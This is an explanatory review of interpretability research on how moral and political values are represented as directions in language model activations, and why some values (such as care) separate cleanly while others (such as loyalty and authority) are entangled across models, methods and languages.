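# Why some values are cleanly separable inside language models and others are entangled

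## What does it mean for a value to be separable or entangled inside a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes those lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the model does this across a vast body of writing and is adjusted to reduce its errors. Nobody labels the writing for kindness or justice, yet researchers find patterns in the numbers that track moral and political distinctions, such as whether a passage concerns harm or cheating, or whether an opinion comes from the left or the right.

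A researcher can read off and change some of these patterns one at a time, while others change along with a neighbouring value or with a general sense of good and bad. The first kind is usually called "separable" and the second "entangled", but different papers mean quite different things by these words.

The lists of values mostly come from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (purity as opposed to degradation). Liberty was added later. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect persons, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. People's own answers only partly fit this scheme. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et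 al., 2026) notes that studies often find several dimensions, but that these are correlated.

The other common list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values, including benevolence, power, conformity and hedonism, in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked models for two opposed values at once, they tended to favour one at the other's expense, such as conformity over hedonism.

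### From a sentence to a direction

Care and fairness will be the running example. The sentence "She gave up her lunch break to comfort a crying child" is about care, and "He split the tips equally among everyone on the shift" is about fairness.

For example, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran his experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. It has 32 layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A sentence has many tokens, so a researcher must choose one list to represent it. Yu and colleagues use the last token's list, while Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averages the lists of all the tokens.

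The 4,096 numbers are coordinates, so each sentence becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space along which some concept might vary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each point as lying at varying distances along thousands of directions at once, which is how a single activation can score high on many concepts.

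The simplest way to find a care direction is to take a difference of means. Yu and colleagues assembled roughly 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation, averaged the model's activations on the care scenarios, and subtracted the average for a comparison set. The resulting direction depends heavily on the comparison set. Subtracting the average for the fairness scenarios leaves what distinguishes care from fairness. If the comparison scenarios merely breach a social convention, the direction also includes what care and fairness have in common, such as being moral matters.

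Training a probe is another way to find a direction. The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the input "care" if the sum passes a threshold. Training picks weights that classify the examples well, and those weights form a direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation at every layer, each on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic.

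The two methods can give different results because a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two clouds of points, while a probe can also use their shape. Braun illustrates this with a case where the clouds overlap heavily along the line joining their centres, but a straight boundary at another angle separates them fairly well.

Steering changes what the model writes by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. The reading along v is (h − b)·v, where b is a constant baseline. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a variant that takes the reading first and then adds just enough of v to bring it to a chosen level.

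### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this presumes that the model keeps care along a direction in the first place. That presumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In the tidy version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* sets out, an activation is a baseline plus a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, each multiplied by a number for how strongly the concept is present:

h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

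In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features linearly, from a weak form, that they represent some features linearly. The strong form is false because several language models represent the days of the week and the months in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers.

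They propose limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts, and stating whether the claim concerns formation or use. A probe that finds care shows that the information has formed, but not that the rest of the model uses it. To test use, a researcher has to alter the information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

Whether a probe finds a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. The survey describes an experiment on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The same thing could happen with values. If a probe for loyalty fails, the model may lack the distinction, or it may draw moral distinctions that no questionnaire uses.

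One version of the hypothesis builds in separability. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, as the language of a text and the sex of its subject can. A direction represents a concept only if adding it makes that concept more likely in the output without changing the probability of any causally separable concept. Care and fairness seem to be causally separable, since a writer can describe a kind act that is unfair (a nurse who lets a frightened patient jump the queue) or a fair one that is unkind. By this standard, a "care direction" that also made fairness more likely would not represent care. The standard is very demanding, and the theory covers only a model's final layer, whereas the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey tend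 to find the cleanest linear structure in the middle layers.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. This matters in practice because stretching the space along some axis changes the angles between directions, while a flat boundary between two clouds of points stays flat and separates them as well as before. Whether two sets of texts are linearly separable is therefore a more robust finding than how far two directions overlap.

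The evidence for linear structure is nonetheless broad. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found it in 11 models, but they found it across scientific topics, not values. Whether values are also linearly separable remains an open question for each value and each model.

### The measures

Four numbers recur in this research. Three describe how well a reading sorts texts, and cosine compares two directions.

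The separation index d' is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for care texts and the average reading for other texts.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen care text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen other text. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUC follows from d'. Draw one reading from each group and subtract. The difference is itself bell-shaped, with an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, and AUC is the chance that it comes out above zero:

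AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d' of 0.15 gives an AUC of about 0.54, a d' of 1 gives 0.76, and a d' of 2 gives 0.92.

The formula holds up reasonably well on real text. Yu and colleagues took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far their readings were from those of a social-norm baseline. Across seven base models, the median distance was 0.39 standard deviations for authority, with an AUC of 0.61, and 0.25 for loyalty, with an AUC of 0.56. From those distances, the formula predicts AUCs of 0.61 and 0.57. These separations are small, with a loyalty post outscoring a baseline post only 56 times in 100, but the paper still describes all its base-model results as "significant linear separability". Strictly, two classes are linearly separable when a flat boundary divides them without error, but many papers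 use the phrase for any reliable difference, so readers need the measured separation to judge how large the difference is.

F1 scores a yes-or-no classifier. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are about care, recall is the share of care texts that the classifier flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.77 for probes that detect four values in questions about climate policy. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on how common the value is in the test. A classifier that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the texts are about care, and about 0.10 if 5% are.

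The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of around ±0.02. A cosine of 0.26 is therefore much larger than we would expect by chance.

Cosine also determines how far one reading contaminates another. Suppose an activation contains some amount of care and some amount of fairness, each along its own direction. The reading along the care direction is then

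(amount of care) + cosine × (amount of fairness)

When the directions for care and fairness have a cosine similarity of 0.26, a text purely about fairness still gets a care reading about a quarter as strong as its fairness reading.

### Four claims behind one word

When a paper calls care and fairness entangled, it may be making any of these claims:

1. No flat boundary tells the classes apart. Probes for care do badly, by AUC, F1 or plain accuracy.
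2. The care direction and the fairness direction overlap, by cosine.
3. Steering care also changes how much fairness appears in what the model writes. This is spillover.
4. The model's ratings of how fair something is follow its ratings of how caring it is, more than human ratings do.

It is tempting to assume that these go together. A small drawing shows why detection and overlap need not.

In a two-dimensional example, neutral texts fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Care texts fill a disc of the same size centred at (13, 3), and fairness texts fill another centred at (13, −3). The arrows from neutral to care and from neutral to fairness are both nearly horizontal, and their cosine is (13 × 13 − 3 × 3) / (13² + 3²) = 160/178, or 0.90. Yet the horizontal line y = 1.5 perfectly separates care texts from the others, and y = −1.5 does the same for fairness texts. Texts with both values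 would lie near (26, 0), and tilting the two lines slightly would classify those correctly too. Both detectors are perfect because they rely on the vertical axis, which contributes very little to either arrow.

A milder form of this happens in real models. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, all six of Reblitz-Richardson's foundation probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. Their directions still had an average cosine of 0.26, and the cosine between care and fairness was also 0.26. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013 under the same procedure, so the method alone does not explain the overlap. However, each probe distinguished one foundation from neutral sentences, not from the other foundations, and the test sets were tiny. The shared component may also be general emotional charge rather than anything specifically moral, and the experiment did not control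 for this.

On spillover, Braun states the textbook view that if two directions are not perpendicular, moving along one will also change the other feature. For readings, this follows from arithmetic, but for behaviour it depends on what the later layers do with the activation. In the drawing, pushing a neutral text along the care arrow moves it mostly east. If later layers respond to how far east a text lies, the output will dwell more on fairness too. If they respond to north and south instead, care will rise and fairness may even fall, although the cosine is still 0.90.

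Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested the textbook view at scale. They steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours each and scored the output on 67. Plain cosine between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five refinements explained 23%. Cosine is also symmetric, while side effects often are not. Among pairs of behaviours where steering toward each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The percentages may not carry over to moral foundations, since the study tested behaviours such as concision and refusal, but no symmetric measure can predict an asymmetric effect in either case.

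Researchers disagree about whether the same direction can be used both to detect a value and to steer it. *BACH-V* (2026) steers with the direction its probe finds, on the reasoning that a direction that detects a concept can also induce it. Pan and colleagues extracted probe and steering directions for four climate values from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines below 0.20, while the steering directions overlapped, with cosines of 0.70–0.85. Cosines between the probe and steering directions were only 0.01–0.09. On this basis, they call the probe directions "causally inert".

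Their own steering results suggest that "inert" is too strong a word for probe directions. Judges compared steered with unsteered answers, and the net score was how often the steered answer put more weight on the intended value, minus how often it put more weight on the others (the spillover). On a smaller Llama model, probe directions scored 5.8 percentage points. Difference-of-means directions scored 5.9 without the paper's correction, which uses the Gram matrix, the table of overlaps between all pairs of directions. But the gap in geometry is large, so a low cosine between two probes is poor evidence that one can steer the two values independently.

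Researchers can test the claim about judgments without access to activations, so they can test it on any model, including closed commercial ones. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had people and models rate sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar. Human ratings on the two scales were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children.

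This is a finding because of the comparison with the human baseline. Grammar and goodness are unrelated, so any correlation between them is a confusion. But people's concern for care is somewhat correlated with their concern for fairness, so a model that rated the two completely independently would be less like its human readers.

### Candidate explanations

Researchers look to the training text to explain why some values come out cleaner than others, and four of its properties are candidates.

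- Frequency is how often the text deals with a value at all.
- Co-occurrence is the company a value keeps, meaning which other values turn up in the same passage.
- Salience is how much a distinction changes the rest of the passage, however rarely it comes up. Few texts treat a place as holy, but in one that does, much of the vocabulary shifts, and a model that tracks the distinction predicts better.
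- Polarization is a property of writers, not of passages. People sort into camps, so that a position on one issue predicts positions on many others.

These properties lead to different predictions. If frequency matters, probes should work poorly on rarely mentioned values, regardless of which other values appear with them. If co-occurrence matters, care and fairness should overlap to the degree that writers invoke them together, even though both are common. If salience matters, a rare value could still be cleanly separable. If polarization matters, there would be a clean left–right direction, but the separate issues that each camp bundles together would be hard to distinguish. In practice, it is hard to test these properties separately because topics that divide people also get written about a lot.

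The closest the survey by Lee and colleagues comes to direct evidence is a finding about facts rather than values. A 2025 study by Merullo and others found that models represent a relation linearly when its two terms often appear together in training, such as a country and its capital, and tend not to when the terms rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive. The survey leaves open whether co-occurrence is the only factor, or a cause at all. Frequent co-occurrence goes with a cleaner representation of a fact because the link between the two terms is what the model has to learn. But for values, the co-occurrence hypothesis predicts that the more often two of them appear together, the more their directions should overlap, which would make them harder to separate.

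## Which values come out separable, and does the ranking hold across models?

Large language models learn from broadly similar text. If that text alone determines which values are cleanly separable, the same values should rank as cleanly separable in most models. Researchers have produced several rankings, which agree only in part.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues made the widest comparison, using seven open models in two versions each. The base version was only pretrained on text, and the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. Two are Llama-3.1 models from Meta, four are Qwen models from Alibaba, and one is from the French company Mistral. Each name includes the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion.

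The directions come from vignettes, which are one-sentence scenes of someone doing something wrong. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Psychologists wrote the originals, and Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style. In a test with a mixture of old and new vignettes, 39 people rated the new ones about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). The comparison set is 216 vignettes about breaches of social convention. Each foundation has one direction per layer.

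For the test on labelled Reddit posts, Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, confident label. The test is still much harder than the constructed sentence pairs on which Reblitz-Richardson's probes were almost perfect, because a direction from tidy one-sentence scenes has to work on what people write online. The paper is not entirely clear about the baseline. Some passages describe it as posts about social norms, and others as all posts without the label in question, which would include posts about other foundations.

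Their main measure is a standardized Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance the readings in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution, divided by the within-group standard deviation. If the two distributions have the same shape, the distance equals the separation index d', so AUC is again roughly Φ(distance/√2).

| Result in base models | Distance | Approximate AUC |
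|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 35 combinations of model and foundation | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty, median of seven models | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Authority, median of seven models | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of five foundations | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the 35 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Authority has the highest median and loyalty the lowest. (The 0.25 for loyalty in the previous section is a slightly different measure, the gap between the averages alone.) Even the best result, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, is an AUC of only about 0.69.

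The choice of model affects separation at least as much as the choice of foundation. The medians for the five foundations all lie between 0.24 and 0.39, while Qwen2.5-7B averages 0.59 across all five. It is one of the smallest models in the set, so greater size does not explain its lead. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation grows steadily from the early layers to the last ones. In the 14B and 32B versions, the directions often point the wrong way in the middle layers, so posts about a foundation score lower than the baseline.

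Such reversals also affect how to read the claim that all 35 combinations are separable. For each combination, Yu and colleagues discard the layers where the direction points the wrong way, then report the remaining layer with the greatest separation. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this rule would discard a third of the layers on average. Separation for loyalty stays near zero in that model's late layers, and fairness and sanctity are both inverted at their final peak. The claim therefore means that each combination has at least one layer where the direction works to some extent. Reporting the best of dozens of layers also inflates every figure somewhat.

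The ranking holds up when the measure changes. Across the 35 combinations, the order by Wasserstein distance has a rank correlation of 0.998 with the order by difference in averages, and 0.975 with the order by AUC. All three measures rank authority first and loyalty last. But they use the same vignettes, posts and layers, so this tests only the choice of measure.

### Separable from what?

All of these figures compare a foundation with a baseline. Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with each other and got very different results. Authority is the easiest foundation to tell from the baseline, but it is almost impossible to tell from loyalty. Across the 14 models, the distance between authority and loyalty ranges from 0.06 in Mistral-7B Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B Instruct, which corresponds to AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.58.

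Sanctity, by contrast, stands apart from the other four foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, its distance from authority is 0.82 (an AUC of about 0.72), compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority.

Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness is closer to authority. Only the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B fit the theory. Overall, fairness, loyalty and authority cluster between care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and later training reward compliance, which would draw the three together. The cluster is tightest in three instruct models, but loyalty and authority are already close in all seven base models, so instruction training cannot be the whole cause.

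Some of this also appears in a different model with a different method. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped his six probe directions in OLMo-2 1B by similarity, loyalty and authority merged first at a representative middle layer, with the highest cosine of any pair (0.33). Fairness was again slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). But sanctity fell into the same group as care at 10 of the 16 layers, rather than standing alone. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to both being about protecting something vulnerable.

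*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports correlations among 1,282 Norwegians' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. Concern for loyalty and concern for authority, which models have difficulty separating, also tend to go together in people, with a correlation of 0.67. But concern for fairness had a correlation of 0.61 with concern for care and only 0.08 with concern for authority, so the closeness of fairness and authority in the models does not reflect which concerns people hold together, at least in Norway. It may reflect what the texts are about, since complaints about unfairness are often about bosses, courts and rules.

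### What instruction training changes

Yu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of every model and found no common pattern in how the training changed each foundation's separability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance for care rose by 0.35, which adds a little under 0.10 to its AUC. In Mistral-7B, the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version had the most separable foundations, the distances for all five foundations fell by 0.09 to 0.34. The distances hardly changed in Llama-3.1-70B and mostly fell slightly in the larger Qwen models.

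The comparison is biased towards showing losses, because Yu and colleagues measured both versions at the layer where the base model did best. If instruction training moved the clearest reading to another layer, the comparison would show a loss even if the new peak were just as high. The gains for care and sanctity are therefore more convincing than the losses. Some of the losses in Qwen are probably real, though, because the layer-by-layer curves show that the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 typically peak no higher than the base versions.

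Reliability improved most clearly between the base and instruct versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers in the base version and only 4% in the instruct version. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figure fell from 25% to 3%. Other model families changed much less.

These differences follow the developer more than the value. No foundation changes in the same direction in every family, so it is hard to attribute the changes to the values themselves. The companies' training recipes are the more obvious explanation, although the study cannot show which part of a recipe is responsible.

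### Steering strength follows a different order

Yu and colleagues also steered models along each foundation's direction while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. The strongest push was 20% of an activation's usual length, and it changed scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. For 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, they found a layer where the intended foundation's score rose and fell almost linearly with the strength of the push.

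The slope of that line measures how steerable the foundation is. In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slopes were 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Care is also the best separated foundation in that model. The two measures disagree for fairness, which is the second most steerable foundation even though its direction is inverted against the baseline in the model's final layers. Authority separates best across the base models, but steering has little effect on it in the instruct model.

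The effect of instruction training on steering varied by model family, with the same split as for separability. Training made all four Qwen models two to four times less steerable, but it made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more steerable. The typical slope, measured per unit of relative push, rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. At the strongest push, a slope of 1.42 moves an answer by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

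These slopes measure only the foundation each direction was meant to change, so they don't show whether the others moved too. Andersen and Dichas measured all five foundations. When they steered Google's Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but authority rose by 8.4 and sanctity by 5.9. They built the direction from a single pair of sentences and tried only one layer, so this is weak evidence about what better steering could do. The result is consistent with the other models, in which loyalty and authority nearly collapsed into one.

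Yu and colleagues also tested what their directions affect by steering models from authority toward care and giving them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Steering toward care should raise benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all) and lower conformity and tradition. Scores moved in the expected direction in 76% of 84 cases, but the cases overlap because some scores are averages of others. Only 4 of the 14 models moved in the expected liberal direction when asked to place themselves politically.

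### Splitting a foundation into parts

A foundation may look blurred because it is made up of several things. Yu and colleagues looked for these parts using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary holds about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for any one token. At each sampled layer, the researchers took the ten features that aligned best with each foundation's direction. They collected the web passages that activated each feature most, had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common, and had five people check the descriptions.

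They report that care splits into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. The first is well supported, since one feature responds to graphic accounts of injury and death. The second is doubtful, because their own table lists the feature number they give for it as an authority feature about organizational management. The table does list other distinct care features, including ones for collective tragedies, disease prevention and advice on kindness. Care therefore seems to have parts, but the division into physical and emotional harm is not established.

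Many of the authority features have little to do with morality. One responds to job titles containing the word "assistant", and others to official guidelines and company hierarchies. Perhaps authority stands out from the baseline partly because institutions have their own vocabulary. The search found no loyalty features that GPT-5.1 could label with confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of their sample (50,000 web documents), which is plausible, but loyalty was also the least separable foundation on Reddit.

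Steering with a foundation's ten best features together moved the questionnaire score more than steering with the foundation's own direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gain was most noticeable for authority and loyalty in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the ordinary directions had done little. A value that barely responds to one direction may therefore respond to another, so low steerability depends partly on the direction used. Steering with the features also lowered the Llama model's general-knowledge score by about 3.4 points at the highest strength.

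### Twelve Chinese social values

Moral Foundations Theory is only one way to divide up values. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the twelve values of an official Chinese framework: four national (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four social (freedom, equality, justice and rule of law) and four personal (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness).

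They used dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it for something else. They drew topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 write 19,200 dilemmas, of which 14,400 passed a check by two annotators. They then translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, which brought the total to 86,400. For each value, they took the difference of means between upholding and sacrificing options, then tested whether the resulting direction could sort options in dilemmas not used to build it.

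It could, with an average accuracy of 0.84 and a range of 0.75 to 0.92 across individual values. Friendliness and freedom separated best, and rule of law and equality worst. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies midway between them, an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a d' of about 1.35. By that estimate, the least separable of these values is separated almost twice as well as the most separable moral foundation in Yu and colleagues' base models.

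That does not show that Chinese social values are more cleanly separable than moral foundations. The test dilemmas came from the same generator as the dilemmas used to find the directions, so the directions did not have to work on ordinary writing. The two studies also tested different things. Yu and colleagues asked whether a text is about fairness, while Xu and colleagues asked whether an option upholds equality or betrays it. Because the option that sacrifices a value usually favours short-term or personal gain, a single direction running from selfish to principled could do well on all twelve values without distinguishing any of them from the others.

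The order may also depend on which option each value is set against. Friendliness is set against plainly unfriendly options such as revenge and power struggles. Rule of law is sometimes set against respectable aims such as innovation or personal development, which might make the contrast less clear. But equality still does badly even though it is set against racial superiority and nepotism. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the order either. They agreed less about equality dilemmas than about most others, but slightly more about rule of law than about friendliness.

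The evidence on differences between languages is indirect. Xu and colleagues give one separability score per value, without naming the model or splitting the scores by language. They do report how strongly models endorse the upholding option in each language, and these differences can be large. Mistral-7B's average endorsement was 64 out of 100 in Chinese, 80 in Japanese, 88 in English and 91 in Russian. Qwen3-8B's averages varied much less, staying between 89 and 94 in the same four languages. In one dilemma, a county governor could push through a tourist resort in the name of local freedom, despite the damage to wildlife. On a scale from 0 to 4, Mistral-7B rated this choice 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

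A model can endorse a value less in one language than in another and still represent it along the same direction in both. In some of the steering results, directions from the Chinese dilemmas also raised endorsement in the other five languages, which suggests that the languages at least partly share those directions.

Steering also turned the separability order almost upside down. Xu and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B preferred the upholding option before and after steering. Here are the changes, in percentage points, for the two best and two worst separated values:

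| Value | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | +5.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| Freedom | −0.2 | +3.8 | +4.6 | +5.6 |
| Rule of law | +15.6 | +8.5 | +29.2 | +21.7 |
| Equality | +6.3 | +10.6 | +10.5 | +9.4 |

Rule of law gained more than any of the other eleven values in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. In English, integrity gained the most, at 13.6. The method adds a direction only when the activation already aligns with it by at least a set amount, so a small gain could mean that the value is hard to steer or that the method seldom added its direction. Even so, these results and the fairness result in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a ranking by separability is a poor guide to which values will respond to steering.

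### Do any values stay clean or blurred?

A further ranking makes it possible to change the method while keeping the Reddit posts. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used the same Reddit collection as Yu and colleagues, along with about 34,000 labelled tweets. He trained a linear classifier for each foundation on the output of LaBSE, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers and does not write text. He then repeated the exercise on Polish translations of the same posts. These are the AUCs:

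| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Every figure is higher than the best result in Yu and colleagues' base models, but the classifiers learned from labelled posts like the test posts, while the vignette directions had to transfer to a different kind of text. The ranking also differs. On Reddit, care comes first, authority second and sanctity last, although sanctity produced the strongest single result in the base models and stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of 14 models. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues dropped posts with several labels or uncertain labels, and sanctity may be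 easy to recognise only in its purest cases.

Translating the posts into Polish leaves the order unchanged on both platforms. This is partly expected, because LaBSE is designed to give a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers, and the Polish posts keep the labels that annotators gave to the English ones. The result shows that the signal survives translation, but posts by Polish writers could still give a different order.

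The topic of the posts matters more. Fairness ranked fourth on Reddit and second on Twitter. Within the two collections, care ranked first in posts about everyday morality, authority in posts about US politics, fairness in election tweets, and loyalty in tweets about the 2015 unrest in Baltimore. Loyalty reached an AUC of 0.88 in the Baltimore tweets, so the foundation that looked weakest in the base models can be very easy to detect when the topic evokes it. In tweets from a hate-speech collection, no foundation had an AUC above 0.60, and care was at chance.

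Reblitz-Richardson also tried to rank foundations by adding random noise to the activations until the probes failed. On average, the sanctity probe withstood slightly more noise than the care probe in OLMo-2 1B, but less in OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The margins of error overlapped heavily in both models, and he concluded that no foundation is reliably more robust than another.

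No value ranks first or last in all of these studies. Care seems the most cleanly separable overall. It ranks first in both of Skórski's collections and stands somewhat apart from the other foundations in most of the 14 models, and friendliness, its closest counterpart among the Chinese values, also separates well. In the base models, however, authority ranks first, though rule of law, perhaps its closest Chinese counterpart, is among the least separable values. Loyalty is often near the bottom, but Baltimore is a striking exception.

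The most repeatable result is that loyalty and authority are entangled. They are hard to tell apart in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models. In OLMo-2 1B, they have the most similar probe directions at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson compared them. In Gemma 4, a push towards loyalty raised authority even more than loyalty.

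## How much of the difference comes from the way values are measured?

Some of the disagreement between rankings may come from how values are measured rather than how models store them. Researchers choose the test texts, the labels, the method for finding a direction and the score. Each choice can make a value look clean or entangled, even if the model stays the same.

### When the same texts carry two values

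Suppose a model represents care and fairness as perpendicular vectors, u and v, each of length 1. Texts about care add u to the activation, texts about fairness add v, and texts about both add both. A researcher collects 200 texts, 100 of them about care. Of the 100 care texts, 75 are also about fairness, compared with 25 of the other 100.

The researcher then takes a difference of means for care. All the care texts contain u and none of the others do, so u comes through in full. But 75% of the care texts contain v, compared with 25% of the others, so half of v comes through as well. The same thing happens in reverse for fairness:

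care direction = u + 0.5v

fairness direction = 0.5u + v

The 0.5 is the correlation between the two labels, usually written φ. Whenever the two values are equally common, the directions come out as u + φv and φu + v. Multiplying them together gives 2φ, and each has a squared length of 1 + φ², so

cosine = 2φ / (1 + φ²)

When the labels correlate at φ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8, even though the model keeps the two values completely separate. Weaker correlations also raise the cosine, to 0.20 at φ = 0.1 and 0.55 at φ = 0.3. Negatively correlated labels make it negative, so the values look like opposites.

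The difference of means is most distorted for values that move the activation only slightly. If fairness moves the activation three times as far as care does, the difference of means for care at φ = 0.5 is u + 1.5v, which points more towards fairness than towards care.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a collection of celebrity photos in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for the two therefore nearly coincide, so steering an image generator towards neckties also adds facial hair. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that attributes can also end up with opposed directions because they rarely appear together, as with moustaches and make-up.

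A trained probe can partly undo the tilt because it also uses the spread of texts within each group. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means and Σ is the within-group covariance, a table of how much the activations vary in each direction. In the example, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its variance. Apart from noise, care texts all sit at the same point along u, but they spread out along v because only some are also about fairness. A high reading along v is therefore weak evidence of care, so the probe gives it little weight.

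With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every direction, the variance is 0.0625 along u and 0.25 along v. The care probe's weights are proportional to 1/0.0625 = 16 on u and 0.5/0.25 = 2 on v, and the cosine between the two probes falls from 0.8 to 0.25. With a standard deviation of 1, the cosine only falls to 0.72. When care is hard to read, fairness is useful evidence of care, so a good detector keeps using fairness.

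*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varied the correlation between concepts. The team generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, then repeated some of them so that, for example, positive sentences were increasingly about science. Probes on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, recovered the separate concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. This result is encouraging, but studies of moral values often have only a few dozen or a few hundred texts per value, which makes the within-group spread much harder to estimate.

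If every text is labeled for every value, researchers can estimate the directions more accurately by solving for all of them at once, treating each activation as the sum of one unknown direction for each value in the text. In the 200-text example, this would return u and v exactly, because 25 texts have only care and 25 have only fairness. If no text had one value without the other, no method could separate u from v without further assumptions.

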